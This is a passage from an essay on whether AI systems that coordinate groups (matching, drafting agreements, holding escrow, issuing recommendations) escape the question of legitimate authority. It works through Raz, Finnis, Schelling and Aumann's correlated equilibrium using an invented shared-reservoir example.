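# Can an AI That Coordinates People, Without Ruling Them, Avoid the Question of Legitimate Authority?

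## The claim that a coordinator does not rule

Political authority is the right to tell other people what to do and to make them do it. States claim this right, and philosophers have long disputed whether any state has it and what could confer it. The same question now arises for AI systems that developers are building to help groups of people agree and act together. These systems gather opinions, suggest terms and introduce strangers who could be useful to each other. Since none of this looks like government, one might argue that a system that gives no orders doesn't have to prove a right to rule, and that its builders can ignore the philosophers' dispute. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as ruling.

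### Power and authority

Power, in the broad sense used by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) in *Automatic Authorities*, is the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. Suppose Alice wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. She has power over him if she can threaten to break his arm, because the threat removes his option of keeping quiet unharmed. She also has power over him if she can change what he believes and wants by showing him evidence that society would benefit from disclosure. Giving someone a new option counts too, as when a social network suggests whom to befriend. For Lazar, the amount of power depends on how strongly it affects a person, how much of that person's life it reaches and how many people it covers. The number of people matters for anything that serves many at once. Someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate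 by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one of them but may still decide the election.

A person has de facto authority when people generally follow their directives because many of them think the person has the right to give them. Legitimate authority is the right to govern, whether or not people recognise it. For example, a man in a reflective jacket who waves cars into a field at a village fair has de facto authority if drivers follow his signals because they assume the organisers put him there. If the organisers didn't appoint him, he lacks legitimate authority. A steward they did appoint would have legitimate authority even if every driver ignored him, but he would lack de facto authority.

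Most contemporary political philosophers draw this distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), though writers in other fields often say "legitimate authority" where a philosopher would say "de facto authority". *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), also by Lazar, further distinguishes having the right to exercise a power from exercising it within its proper limits. Procedural legitimacy means exercising power within rules that those subject to it can know, check and enforce. A steward whom the organisers did appoint, but who takes bribes for spots in the shade, has authority but lacks procedural legitimacy.

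### Two problems that groups face

In a coordination problem, each person does best by fitting their action to what others do, and more than one joint arrangement would work. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 theory of convention on such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives some everyday examples. In one, two friends want to dine together, and either of two restaurants will do, provided both pick the same one. In another, a phone call cuts out and someone has to ring back, but if both dial, both get a busy signal. The phone case involves a mild conflict of interest, because each person would rather the other paid for the call, though either would sooner pay than not talk.

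In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all contributed, but each person gains by leaving it to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of a shared meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours can manage it because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". Better information would not solve this, since everyone may know exactly what the rest will do and still prefer not to contribute.

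An invented case shows both problems. Three equal districts share a reservoir and ask an AI to coordinate their water use. The AI can read the meters, talk with the three councils and make proposals to them, but it cannot fine or compel anyone.

The districts need a pumping timetable. The main pipe gives full pressure to only one district at a time, so they have to split the day into morning, evening and night turns. The three districts can divide these turns in six ways. Any of the six is better than no timetable, and once one is in use, no district gains by pumping out of turn, because it would get only a trickle. This is a coordination problem with some conflict, since nobody likes the night turn.

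In a dry summer the districts also need to save water, which creates a collective action problem. Suppose a district that saves gives up 2 units of benefit, and the water it leaves in the reservoir is worth 1 unit to each of the three districts. If all save, each gets 3, gives up 2 and comes out 1 ahead. But a district that stops saving loses only the 1 unit it got from its own saving, and keeps the 2 it would have given up. Each district therefore gains by stopping whatever the others do, but if all three stop, they all end at 0.

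The AI can settle the timetable by announcing one, because each council has a reason to follow it once it expects the others to. But announcing that everyone should save water doesn't change what anyone gains or loses by saving it.

### What AI agents do for groups

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude models represented 69 Anthropic employees in an office marketplace. Claude asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then haggled with one another and closed 186 deals for real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total.

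In June 2026 the organisers of a month-long pop-up village in California offered residents a total of 239 personal agents, which recommended events and negotiated introductions with other people's agents (Cosmos Institute, *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes online deliberations with real participants in which personal agents represented people who cannot be present for every decision that others make about them. Other systems summarise a group's views and draft statements that the group can accept or reject.

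### The argument

The case for exempting such systems from the question of legitimate authority has three premises.

1. Only those who rule, by giving binding directives and enforcing them, must show a right to do so.
2. A coordinator only informs, proposes, matches and relays.
3. What people do on a proposal they may decline is their own choice.

Therefore a coordinator needs no right to rule.

Premise 1 is close to how philosophers usually frame the question of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes authority as a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them, and someone who only makes suggestions claims no such right. Premise 2 is a factual claim about a particular system, so it can be true of some coordinators and not others.

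The purpose of premise 3 is less obvious, because the conclusion already follows from the other two. It serves as a reply to critics who say that command is only one form of power, and that a body with enough influence over what people do may owe them a justification even if it never issues an order. The reply is that people always took the last step themselves, so the outcome is theirs. Without that reply, premise 1 looks like little more than a decision about how to use the word "rule". Lazar is a critic of this kind. In *Lecture I* (2024), he holds that algorithmic intermediaries already govern a significant part of people's lives.

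The argument is appealing partly because it fits ordinary life. When a friend proposes a restaurant, nobody asks what right she has to do so. Order can also arise with no one in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of inmates in prisoner-of-war camps, who have settled on cigarettes as money without any central guidance. The argument would also free a coordinator from a demanding requirement. If legitimate authority requires the actual consent of the governed, as one family of theories holds, then few states have it, or perhaps none. A coordinator that doesn't need legitimate authority wouldn't have to obtain that consent.

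AI coordination also has a practical motive. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* says that human language carries roughly forty bits per second, and that this rate probably limits how well communities can coordinate, because they often rely on a few people to turn what everyone else says into joint action. AI agents that talk to one another could raise that limit. A secure AI intermediary could also use confidential facts from both sides of a negotiation to find a deal, without disclosing them.

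Forethought's Owen Cotton-Barratt and three colleagues set out a broad programme of this kind in April 2026, in *Design sketches: defense-favoured coordination tech*. The purpose, in Forethought's own summary, is to make it faster and cheaper for groups to resolve disagreements, identify coalitions and negotiate deals from which every side gains. There are six sketches:

- In fast facilitation, a system holds short private conversations with between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree and differ, and proposes next steps. People approve or complain, and the system revises until a version has broad backing.
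- In automated negotiation, each party has its own delegate agent, meaning an AI agent that negotiates or decides on behalf of one person or organisation. A neutral mediator searches for terms that all the parties would think well of.
- Background networking finds people who would want to know each other.
- An arbitration service settles disputes under contracts whose parties opted in.
- Confidential monitoring lets one organisation check another's conduct without seeing its secrets.
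- A tool for democratic oversight compares what public institutions claim with their internal records.

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues do not argue from the three premises, and they worry about misuse, including collusion between companies and coup plots by small groups. But their facilitator and mediator fit premises 2 and 3, because the system only makes proposals and people decide. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, relies more on voluntary choice and contrasts bargaining between personal agents with "the coercive hand of the state".

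### Five roles, by rising influence

A coordinator is a person or system that helps people act together by informing, proposing, matching or relaying, without commanding them. The word covers jobs that differ greatly in importance.

The lightest form of coordination is announcing a signal. Two friends who prefer different restaurants can toss a coin and follow the result. Traffic lights work similarly. Although the police enforce them, a driver who sees cross traffic moving on green already has enough reason to stop. For the reservoir, the AI would draw one of the six timetables at random and publish it. Somebody would have to decide to give all six equal odds, but after that there would be very little left to influence.

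A matching system determines which people hear about each other. In the Californian village, the matching service identified 9,688 possible connections and told people about 572 of them. People accepted 147, meaning that they began chatting. They could decline any of the 572, but they had no chance to accept or decline the roughly nine thousand they were never shown. The Cosmos Institute, which helped run the experiment, expects that such a system "will quickly become politically relevant", because it influences what people notice and whom they meet. The reservoir AI might connect the engineers of a district that has spare storage tanks with those of a district that has a spare pump, and the third council may never learn that there was a deal to join.

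Drafting an agreement goes further, because the draft sets the terms people then argue over. Suppose the AI interviews the three councils and writes a drought plan. The plan needs a baseline for measuring savings, and choosing last year's water use favours a district that was wasteful last year. The councils can remove that clause if they notice its effect.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisors, coaches and delegates in multi-party negotiation. An advisor or a coach leaves the reply to its user, while a delegate accepts terms in the user's name. The agents in Project Deal never went back to their owners for approval. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with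 the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they had done worse.

The village went beyond private trades by having AI personas, which residents had set up, divide $10,000 of community money among proposals that included 3D-printer filament and a sauna. The residents did not confirm the result before it went on the ledger. Premise 3 is about proposals that people may decline, but these residents had their say when they wrote their personas' values and did not vote on the allocation itself.

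A coordinator's most influential role is getting people to keep their agreements, either by holding escrow (money or goods that a third party keeps until agreed conditions are met) or by keeping reputation scores. The collective action half of the reservoir case creates a demand for this role. Repeated dealings are sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. The economist Robert Sugden argues, in work discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "cooperate as long as the other side does" can become a convention among people who meet repeatedly. A reputation score helps by showing each council who saved water last summer.

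People have usually relied on an outside enforcer to uphold agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of AI agents that write their own contracts, points out a difficulty: the enforcer has to know what the parties agreed before it can intervene correctly. A coordinator that drafted the agreement and reads the meters has better information about this than any court. In Forethought's arbitration sketch, the system therefore carries out remedies itself, by releasing escrow or applying penalties, and people can appeal to a human. Lazar describes a cruder version, in which a smart contract (an agreement that software executes automatically) disables a driver's car after a missed lease payment until payments resume.

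The reservoir AI has no such tool, but suppose the councils gave it one. Each council deposits 2 units at the start of the summer, and the AI returns the deposit only if the district's meter shows that it saved water. A district that stops saving still gains 1 unit from the extra water but loses its deposit of 2, so saving is its best choice whatever the others do. The AI has solved the problem without giving an order, and every council agreed freely. But the AI can now take 2 units from a council based on its own reading of a meter, which is hard to distinguish from a fine.

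## What authority is, and whether coordination needs it

Premise 1 treats ruling as giving binding directives and enforcing them, but the AI that holds the councils' deposits enforces an agreement without giving directives. A respected engineer who published a pumping timetable might give directives and enforce nothing. Whether either of them rules depends on what authority is, and philosophers use at least three concepts of it.

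### Three concepts of authority

The least demanding concept of authority is a liberty to issue directives and enforce them. A state has this liberty if it does no wrong when it makes rules and compels people to follow them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the liberty doesn't depend on whether anyone has a duty to obey, or even a duty not to interfere. A smuggler could run from such a state's customs officers, and they could chase him, without either side wronging the other.

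A more demanding concept of authority is the power to impose duties. Ordinary people have small powers of a similar kind. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat creates a duty for herself, and someone who lends out a car changes what the borrower may do with it. A political authority can create duties for other people. When a legislature with this power sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers acquire a new duty not to exceed it.

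The full right to rule includes the liberty, the power and a claim to obedience. If a legislature has this right, drivers owe it to the legislature to keep to the speed limit.

Philosophers disagree about whether the bare liberty counts as authority. Finnis (2011), in *Philosophy of Law*, calls any such concept inferior "to the point of irrelevance" to one on which authority normally creates obligations. Dagger, in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, reports that a number of philosophers have instead broken or weakened the link between authority and obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) raises a difficulty for them, which is whether offenders have a duty to pay the penalty when a state has a right to enforce its rules. If offenders do have that duty, the theory again includes a duty to obey, though a narrower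 one. If they don't, the theory conflicts with how officials see the matter, since no judge thinks that people are free to avoid paying their fines.

In the reservoir case, if enforcement alone counts as authority, the AI needs a justification for keeping a district's 2-unit deposit, even if no council ever has a duty to do what it proposes. If only the power to impose duties counts, premise 1 would not apply to the AI even if it confiscated deposits all summer. That is hard to believe, so premise 1 should cover anyone who gives binding directives or enforces terms. The councils' agreement to the deposits may well justify keeping them, but the AI still needs that justification.

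### Orders and advice

An AI that forecasts the reservoir's level gives the councils a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does. Philosophers call this theoretical authority. Political authority is practical, meaning its directives are supposed to be reasons for action. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that obeying someone means doing what he tells you to do "because he tells you to do it".

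Most theorists agree that the reasons an authority's directives give people are content-independent, meaning they come from who issued the directive and not from what it requires. If the AI had authority over pumping and assigned a council the evening turn, the council would have a reason to pump in the evening. It would have had just as much reason to pump in the morning if the AI had assigned it the morning turn.

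Many theorists add that the reasons are pre-emptive, meaning that they exclude some competing reasons instead of only being weighed against them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz analyzes a pre-emptive reason as a reason to do something combined with an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain competing considerations. Suppose a manager has authority over what her employees do at work, but not over questions of safety. When she assigns a task, an employee may no longer choose a different one because he thinks it would be more efficient, but he may still refuse the task because it is dangerous.

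A council that recalculates every timetable and follows only the ones it agrees with is using the AI as an adviser rather than as an authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an argument that authority would be no different from advice if people could identify an authoritative statement only by judging whether its content deserved acceptance.

Critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replies that people should look out for clear mistakes and otherwise follow the directive. A council can see, without redoing the hydraulics, that something is wrong with a timetable that has two districts pumping at noon.

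### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already had reason to do. It has three parts:

1. **The dependence thesis.** An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. People already have reason to give a fair share towards common needs, for example, and a good tax law tells them how much and to whom.
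2. **The normal justification thesis.** The normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that this person would do better, by the reasons that apply to him, if he accepted the directives as binding than if he tried to follow those reasons directly.
3. **The pre-emption thesis.** The directives replace the person's own weighing of the reasons and do not simply add to it.

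A hypothetical example shows why the pre-emption thesis belongs with the rest. Suppose the AI picks the better of two pumping options nine times in ten, and a council alone does so seven times in ten. A council that follows the AI only when they agree will always do what it would have done anyway, so it will still be right seven times in ten. To benefit from the AI's better judgement, the council has to follow the AI even when they disagree.

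Raz also sets a limit, the independence condition, which excludes authority from matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose, but it would still be better for him to choose his own friends.

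Authority of this kind is piecemeal. It covers only the people who would do better by following it, on the matters where they would do better, so Raz doubts that any state has all the authority it claims. But he considers the "ability to secure coordination" a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, and perhaps the main one. A person's knowledge is limited, his judgement may be biased and his resolve may be weak, so a public body may judge better than he can when a joint scheme deserves his contribution.

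### An AI that is reliably right

Even if an AI reliably knows the best joint plan for three districts, its directive to one of them meets the normal justification thesis only if enough of the others will follow the plan too. The best plan for the three together may not be what one district has most reason to do today. Suppose the AI correctly works out that a new pumping timetable would be better than the one in use. If one district switches and the other two don't, it will pump during a neighbour's turn and get only a trickle. The AI's accuracy can't guarantee that the others will follow, so the AI already needs something close to de facto authority before its directives can help anyone.

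Even if everyone follows the AI's plan, the dependence thesis restricts what the AI may take into account. If its developer also sells electricity, and the AI moves pumping to the hours when the developer has power to spare, that part of the plan is not based on the districts' reasons. The independence condition also limits which questions the AI may decide. The AI may know better than the councils how to keep up the pressure in the pipe, but whether a town should close its swimming pool to save its allotments may be a question for the residents, even if they answer it badly.

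Raz's later work appears to contain one more requirement, that "to exist authorities must be knowable" (quoted in Kirby 2017, *The Service Conception*). On Kirby's reading, people must believe that the authority meets the other conditions, and a reasonable inquiry must be able to confirm that it does. Otherwise they would follow the right authority only by luck. Kirby argues that Raz can't easily keep this requirement. It ensures that obedience remains an exercise of people's own judgement about whom to follow, but it also prevents a government from having authority on the strength of true beliefs about the good life that its citizens reject. Other parts of Raz's work seem to need governments to be able to have such authority. Placani (2021) doubts that satisfying the requirement is feasible at all.

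If Raz does keep it, an AI could be right every time and still lack authority. Each council sees its own meters and bills, but not what would have happened under another timetable. The councils cannot tell a reliable AI from a lucky one unless the AI's operator publishes a record that outsiders can test.

Other critics think reliability is the wrong basis for authority even when everyone knows about it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would earn more by following her instructions to the letter. The normal justification thesis seems to imply that she has authority over him. Yet she has no standing to demand that he comply, and he doesn't answer to her if he refuses. Raz replies that a duty to follow directives need not be owed to the person who gives them. Raz's defenders can also say that the adviser's instructions are conditional on the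 client wanting wealth, which he is free not to pursue.

The second defence would be weaker for the reservoir, because a council is not free to stop supplying its hospital. If the AI's timetable really is the best way to supply the hospital, the council's reason to follow it is more than financial prudence. Darwall's question about standing remains, though, because a council that failed its hospital would be accountable to the patients, and it is hard to see why it should be accountable to the AI.

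The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives the example of George, an opponent of the Nazis whom they ask to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he is bad at the job and will slow production more by following orders than any other candidate would. Since following Nazi orders helps him act on his own reasons better, the normal justification thesis implies that the Nazis have authority over him. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion. Nathan Adams proposes adding that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. An AI could earn trust through its record, but it is less clear that a program can recognise a responsibility. Meeting that condition would probably fall to whoever runs it.

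So being right is not enough to give the AI authority. On Raz's theory, its word could bind a council on technical questions that the council need not settle for itself, if the other councils will follow too and the council can know that the AI is reliable. On Darwall's theory, even meeting these conditions would not give it authority.

### The dispute over coordination

The philosopher of law John Finnis starts instead from the claim that a group needs someone to choose. Many of the arrangements a community needs could reasonably take several forms. Somebody has to pick one, and the choice benefits the community only if nearly everyone keeps to it, including people who would have picked another. In *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, Finnis (1985) concludes that to coordinate a group, "There must be either unanimity or authority."

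Other legal theorists had already asked how much coordination could explain. Gans (1981), in *The Normativity of Law and Its Co-ordinative Function*, tried to use it to explain the binding force of law, which many writers had traced to morality or sanctions. He held that coordination always serves some further cooperative goal. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had offered dress codes as a counterexample, since guests at a party seem to have no goal beyond dressing alike. Gans answered that they also want nobody to be embarrassed. Ullmann-Margalit (1981), in *Is Law a Co-ordinative Authority?*, agreed that coordination ordinarily has some further purpose but denied that avoiding embarrassment was a cooperative goal in her sense.

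The disagreement affects where a duty could come from. If coordination serves a goal that people must pursue anyway, such as safe roads, they may have a duty to follow whatever arrangement achieves it. But if people only want to match one another, as guests do when they dress for a party, someone who wears the wrong clothes makes himself uncomfortable and wrongs nobody.

The main objection to grounding authority in coordination is that salience can coordinate people without authority. An option is salient when it stands out, so that each person expects the others to choose it. It needn't be better than the rest. Precedent or an announcement can make an option salient.

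Suppose two friends lose each other at a fair, and a loudspeaker happens to mention the clock tower. Both go there because each expects to find the other. If one learned that the other hadn't heard the announcement, she would no longer have a reason to go, even though the announcement hadn't changed. A duty to obey it would not disappear so easily. She also doesn't have to set aside any of her own reasons, as she would for a pre-emptive directive, because those reasons already favor going. Critics of Finnis and Gans, including Green (1983) in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good*, object that a coordinator's announcement changes what people expect of each other, and that the rest follows from what they already wanted.

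Finnis accepts much of this for coordination problems in the game theorists' sense, which is also how this report uses the term. Once everyone can see the solution, departing from it is "not so much wrong as irrational". But he thinks Green's criticism misses its target, because Finnis uses "coordination problem" more broadly, for any situation where many people could gain substantially by acting together, have enough shared interest to make that attractive, and need to settle on a pattern. Some of them may prefer no pattern to the one adopted.

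Finnis and Raz argued over the example of a polluted river. Raz wrote that it "matters not at all" to a person's moral reasoning whether law, enthusiastic campaigners or spontaneous habit keeps a river clean. Once enough people are keeping it clean, he argued, each person has a reason to join in, and the law adds nothing to that reason. Finnis replied with the example of a farmer on the bank who thinks the clean-water policy is a mistake and will lose money by it. In Finnis's view, neither a campaign nor his neighbours' habit gives the farmer sufficient reason to comply.

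Finnis lists four policies a community could reasonably adopt for its river: keep the water pure, let everyone use the river as a free sewer, sell unlimited rights to pollute, or allow limited dumping under supervision. If a quarter of the people favour each policy and act on their preference, no policy brings significant benefits. The community therefore needs a procedure for choosing one, and nearly everyone has to treat the result as settled, whatever they think of the chosen policy.

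Finnis argues that the farmer should defer to the law and not to the campaign because the law is a "seamless web". The same body of law that forbids him to foul the river also forbids his neighbours to burn down his barn and makes his customers pay for their grain. He takes those benefits, so in fairness he should accept the burdens. The farmer also thinks that voting is a fair way to settle such questions, and he expects other people to comply when his side wins.

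Finnis and Green agree more than their exchange suggests. The farmer gains by polluting whatever the others do, so he faces a collective action problem, which salience doesn't solve. Green's objection holds where everyone wants to match the others, but Finnis needs authority mostly where some people don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Raz both also argue that if complying helps to secure an important good, this is an ordinary reason to comply. That reply applies to the farmer too, since he may weigh even a strong reason of this kind against his losses. Green has also argued that law can solve some problems of cooperation by supplying information or changing incentives, without any deference to authority.

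Finnis's case for law is also hard to transfer to an AI. His farmer has a duty because thousands of legal rules protect him in other parts of his life. An AI that only schedules pumps gives a council no such protection, so its announcement is closer to the campaign that the farmer may ignore. Its plans would have the force of law if a legislature adopted them. Otherwise, the argument from fairness would become stronger as the AI took over more of what the districts depend on.

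### Three cases

In a country where everyone drives on the left, a driver has an overwhelming reason to do the same, even if no law requires it. She also has a duty to keep left, because she has a duty not to kill people. The law contributed by settling which side was safe. Green's view fits this case well.

When a government announces that everyone will switch to driving on the right at three o'clock on Sunday morning, drivers have no existing habit of driving on the right to follow. They will switch only if they expect other drivers to trust the announcement. If a radio host announced the same change, it would either have no effect or cause deadly crashes. Finnis calls the law's advantage here "general salience", meaning that the law is presented as the place to look for a solution to every problem of this kind. The switch could still work without legitimate authority, because drivers need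 only believe that other drivers will obey.

When the lights fail at a busy junction and someone starts directing traffic, the salience view and Raz's theory have the same implications for drivers as long as the traffic is heavy. They differ when the controller signals a driver to wait and the crossing road looks empty. On the salience view, his raised hand only indicates what the other cars will do, so if there are no other cars, she has no reason to wait. On Raz's theory she does, because he can see both roads and may have spotted an ambulance, and she benefits from his better view only if she doesn't second-guess him.

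Neither theory depends on the controller being a police officer, so drivers would have much the same reason to follow a competent passer-by. They would also have much the same reason to follow an officer who let his friends through first, since driving into the cross traffic would be worse than waiting. Their willingness to follow gives the controller power over who waits, and they would keep following despite some abuse of that power.

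Suppose the AI publishes a timetable for pumping from the reservoir that gives the night turn to the northern district, which has to pay its engineers extra for night work. The other two councils adopt it. The northern council dislikes the plan but will pump at night, because it would get only a trickle at any other hour. Green's view fully explains this case. The council complies even though it has no duty to obey the AI.

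In the drought plan, by contrast, the AI proposes that all three districts save water, and the northern council thinks the plan is bad. The council would gain by letting the other two districts save water while its own did not, however salient the plan becomes.

Finnis's appeal to fairness works better. The northern district has benefited from the others' savings, so it ought to do its part. But it owes that duty to the other two districts, and the duty doesn't necessarily match what the AI proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about taxes. Fairness requires a person to pay her fair share, and the law may require more or less. If the AI's baseline requires too much of the north, fairness supports only part of the plan.

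### What salience leaves to justify

The salience view might seem to let the coordinator avoid the question of legitimate authority. If the councils have no duty to obey the AI, then the AI needs no right to their obedience, and premise 1 does not apply to it.

Whether people have a duty to obey a power is a separate question from whether that power is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who deny a general duty to obey the law often still think the state may enforce it. They don't conclude that the state may enforce whatever it likes. Similarly, a coordinator that nobody has a duty to obey can still owe people a reason for how it treats them.

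The northern council complies because the other two do. Once they have adopted the timetable, the northern council's freedom to decline is worth very little, which weakens premise 3, that the outcome is each council's own choice. Whoever picked the timetable decided which district would pay for night work, and no one had to give an order for that decision to take effect.

A defender of the coordinator could reply that many things shape behaviour without needing a right to do so. Prices in a competitive market, for example, affect what people make and buy, and nobody asks what entitles the market to influence them. But nobody sets those prices, so the comparison roughly fits an AI that draws a timetable by lot, but not one that selects a timetable on grounds of its own. Lazar would say that the second kind of system can govern people without commanding them.

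Premise 1 is therefore right that a coordinator that doesn't claim obedience doesn't have to show that it deserves any. It still has to justify the arrangements it selects, to the extent that it had a choice and that they burden people. If the northern district gets the night turn for a third year, its council can reasonably ask why. The operator could point to a fair lottery, but it wouldn't be enough to say that the council never had a duty to comply, because the council would have had to pump at night anyway.

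## Choosing one solution among several

Game theory can quantify how much choice a coordinator has and how much that choice matters to people, because it specifies when people have reason to follow a recommendation and what each of them gets by following it.

### Focal points

An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no one would gain by changing only their own action. When a game has several equilibria, the players' interests don't determine which one they will reach. The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of them chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

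A person can also create a focal point, as when a passer-by directs traffic. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960/1980) says that drivers concede the passer-by "the power to discriminate among cars" because even those he holds back longest are better off than they would be without him. At a square dance, everyone may dislike the dances the caller picks, but nobody can dance anything else while he has the microphone. Schelling adds that the white line down the middle of a road could probably be far off-center before the drivers with less room would gain by ignoring it.

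The economist Roger Myerson gives an example in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*. Some strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each secretly writes down one name. If they all write the same name, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. The players may well all name the person with the crown. If they do, whoever placed the crown has given that player an extra $100 without ordering or paying anybody.

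The crown works only because naming the same person is an equilibrium. If each player instead got $100 every time somebody wrote his name, everyone would write his own name and ignore the crown.

In the crown game, even the players whom nobody names get $100. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains property rights with a game that can leave the loser with nothing. Two people want an asset worth 99, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. When nothing indicates who should give way, there is an equilibrium in which each claims it 99 times in 100, and the losses from fighting cancel out their expected gains. Suppose a mutual friend then says that the asset belongs to the first person. The second person now expects a fight if she claims it, so she gives way and gets 0, the same as she expected before he spoke. The friend has assigned property worth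 99, and only the fear of a fight enforces his decision.

Myerson notes that this power can be profitable for whoever holds it. He also calls trying to coordinate people on one equilibrium rather than another "intrinsically political", since it is one of the basic things political leaders do. The loser might look for a second friend who would decide differently, so the first friend's power lasts only while both people agree that the decision was his to make and is final.

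### Recommendations that nobody gains by ignoring

Game theorists have an exact condition for when people will follow a coordinator that can't punish them. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, imagines a chance device that draws a combination of actions and suggests to each player his own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from his suggestion while the others follow theirs. In symbols, let p(a, s) be the probability that the device suggests action a to a player and actions s to the others, and let u be that player's payoff. Then for every suggestion a and every alternative b:

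Σₛ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

Suppose the northern and southern districts have to choose between two pumping plans, X and Y. The north does better under X and the south under Y. If they follow different plans, neither gets any pressure. The table gives the north's payoff first.

| | South follows X | South follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| North follows X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| North follows Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

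The councils are in equilibrium if both follow X or both follow Y. If nothing makes either plan stand out, they may end up in a third equilibrium, where each chooses at random and picks its own plan three times in four. The north then gets 3 × ¼ = 0.75 on average from choosing X and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 from choosing Y, so it has no reason to change its odds. The same is true of the south, so each district gets 0.75 on average, and their choices match only three times in eight.

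Now let the AI recommend a plan to both. If it always recommends X, the districts get (3, 1). The south follows because it gets 1 by following and 0 by refusing. If the AI tosses a fair coin, each district gets 2 on average. In general, if the AI recommends X with probability λ, the average payoffs are:

- North: 3λ + 1(1 − λ) = 1 + 2λ
- South: 1λ + 3(1 − λ) = 3 − 2λ

Every value of λ from 0 to 1 passes Aumann's test, since any random mixture of equilibria is a correlated equilibrium.

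Both districts gain from having a coordinator, whichever λ it uses, and their combined payoff rises from 1.5 to 4. But each district is sure of gaining only 0.25, because the less favoured one could get as little as 1. The AI's choice of λ determines how the other 2 units are divided. The councils would obey at any λ, so their obedience doesn't constrain that choice.

A council could try to commit first. Schelling describes a couple arguing by telephone over where to have dinner. The wife wins by announcing where she is going and hanging up. If the south announced that it would follow Y, and the north believed it could not back down, the north's best reply would be Y, whatever the AI recommended. But the north could try the same tactic, and if both did, both would get 0.

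The comparison with 0.75 also assumes that the districts had no arrangement before the AI arrived. Suppose they have used Y for years and the AI announces a switch to X. If the south expects the north to switch, it will switch too, and its payoff will fall from 3 to 1. The south has a good reason to follow the AI's advice, but it would have been better off if the AI had given none. So people's willingness to follow a coordinator doesn't show that the coordinator is good for them, which is a problem for anyone who relies on premise 3.

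Aumann's condition also covers devices that tell each player only his own part. Suppose two districts share a well, and each can draw from it lightly or heavily. With the payoffs from one of Aumann's examples, each gets 6 if both draw lightly. If only one draws heavily, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both draw heavily, the well fails and both get 0. The AI picks at random, with equal odds, among three outcomes: both draw lightly, only the north draws heavily, or only the south does. It then tells each district privately what to do.

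A district that hears "lightly" knows there is an even chance that the other heard the same, so it averages 4 by complying and 3.5 by drawing heavily. A district that hears "heavily" knows the other heard "lightly", so it gets 7 by complying and 6 by drawing lightly. Both comply, and each averages 5. A public coin toss over who draws heavily would give each an average of only 4.5.

This works only while the AI keeps its messages private. If a district found out that both had heard "lightly", it would draw heavily and take 7. The AI can publish its odds, but it can't reveal each day's random choice before the districts act. Schelling gives a simpler example of useful secrecy, in which a mediator compares two parties' offers and tells them only whether the offers are compatible.

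A device that only suggests actions cannot make a district save water in a drought, because saving water is a collective action problem called a prisoner's dilemma. Aumann notes that a player in this kind of problem who is told to "cooperate" always gains by refusing, however the device draws its suggestions.

Where recommendations work, the power to enforce them may add little. Horner, Morelli and Squintani compared a mediator who can propose only self-enforcing agreements with an arbitrator who can enforce her decisions. In their model of disputes that may end in war, the arbitrator was no better at preventing conflict. The result is limited to that model, and enforcement matters in other cases, such as the drought. Still, the result means that the absence of enforcement, which is central to premise 1, is poor evidence that a coordinator has little influence.

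Human mediators, like the reservoir AI, get their leverage partly from how badly the parties need a solution. In the pumping example, the south accepts 1 because its alternative is 0. Zartman and Touval (1985) studied international mediations, including Algeria's between Iran and Iraq in 1975, and found that parties accept a mediator for its ability to produce an attractive outcome rather than its neutrality.

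### Which side proposes

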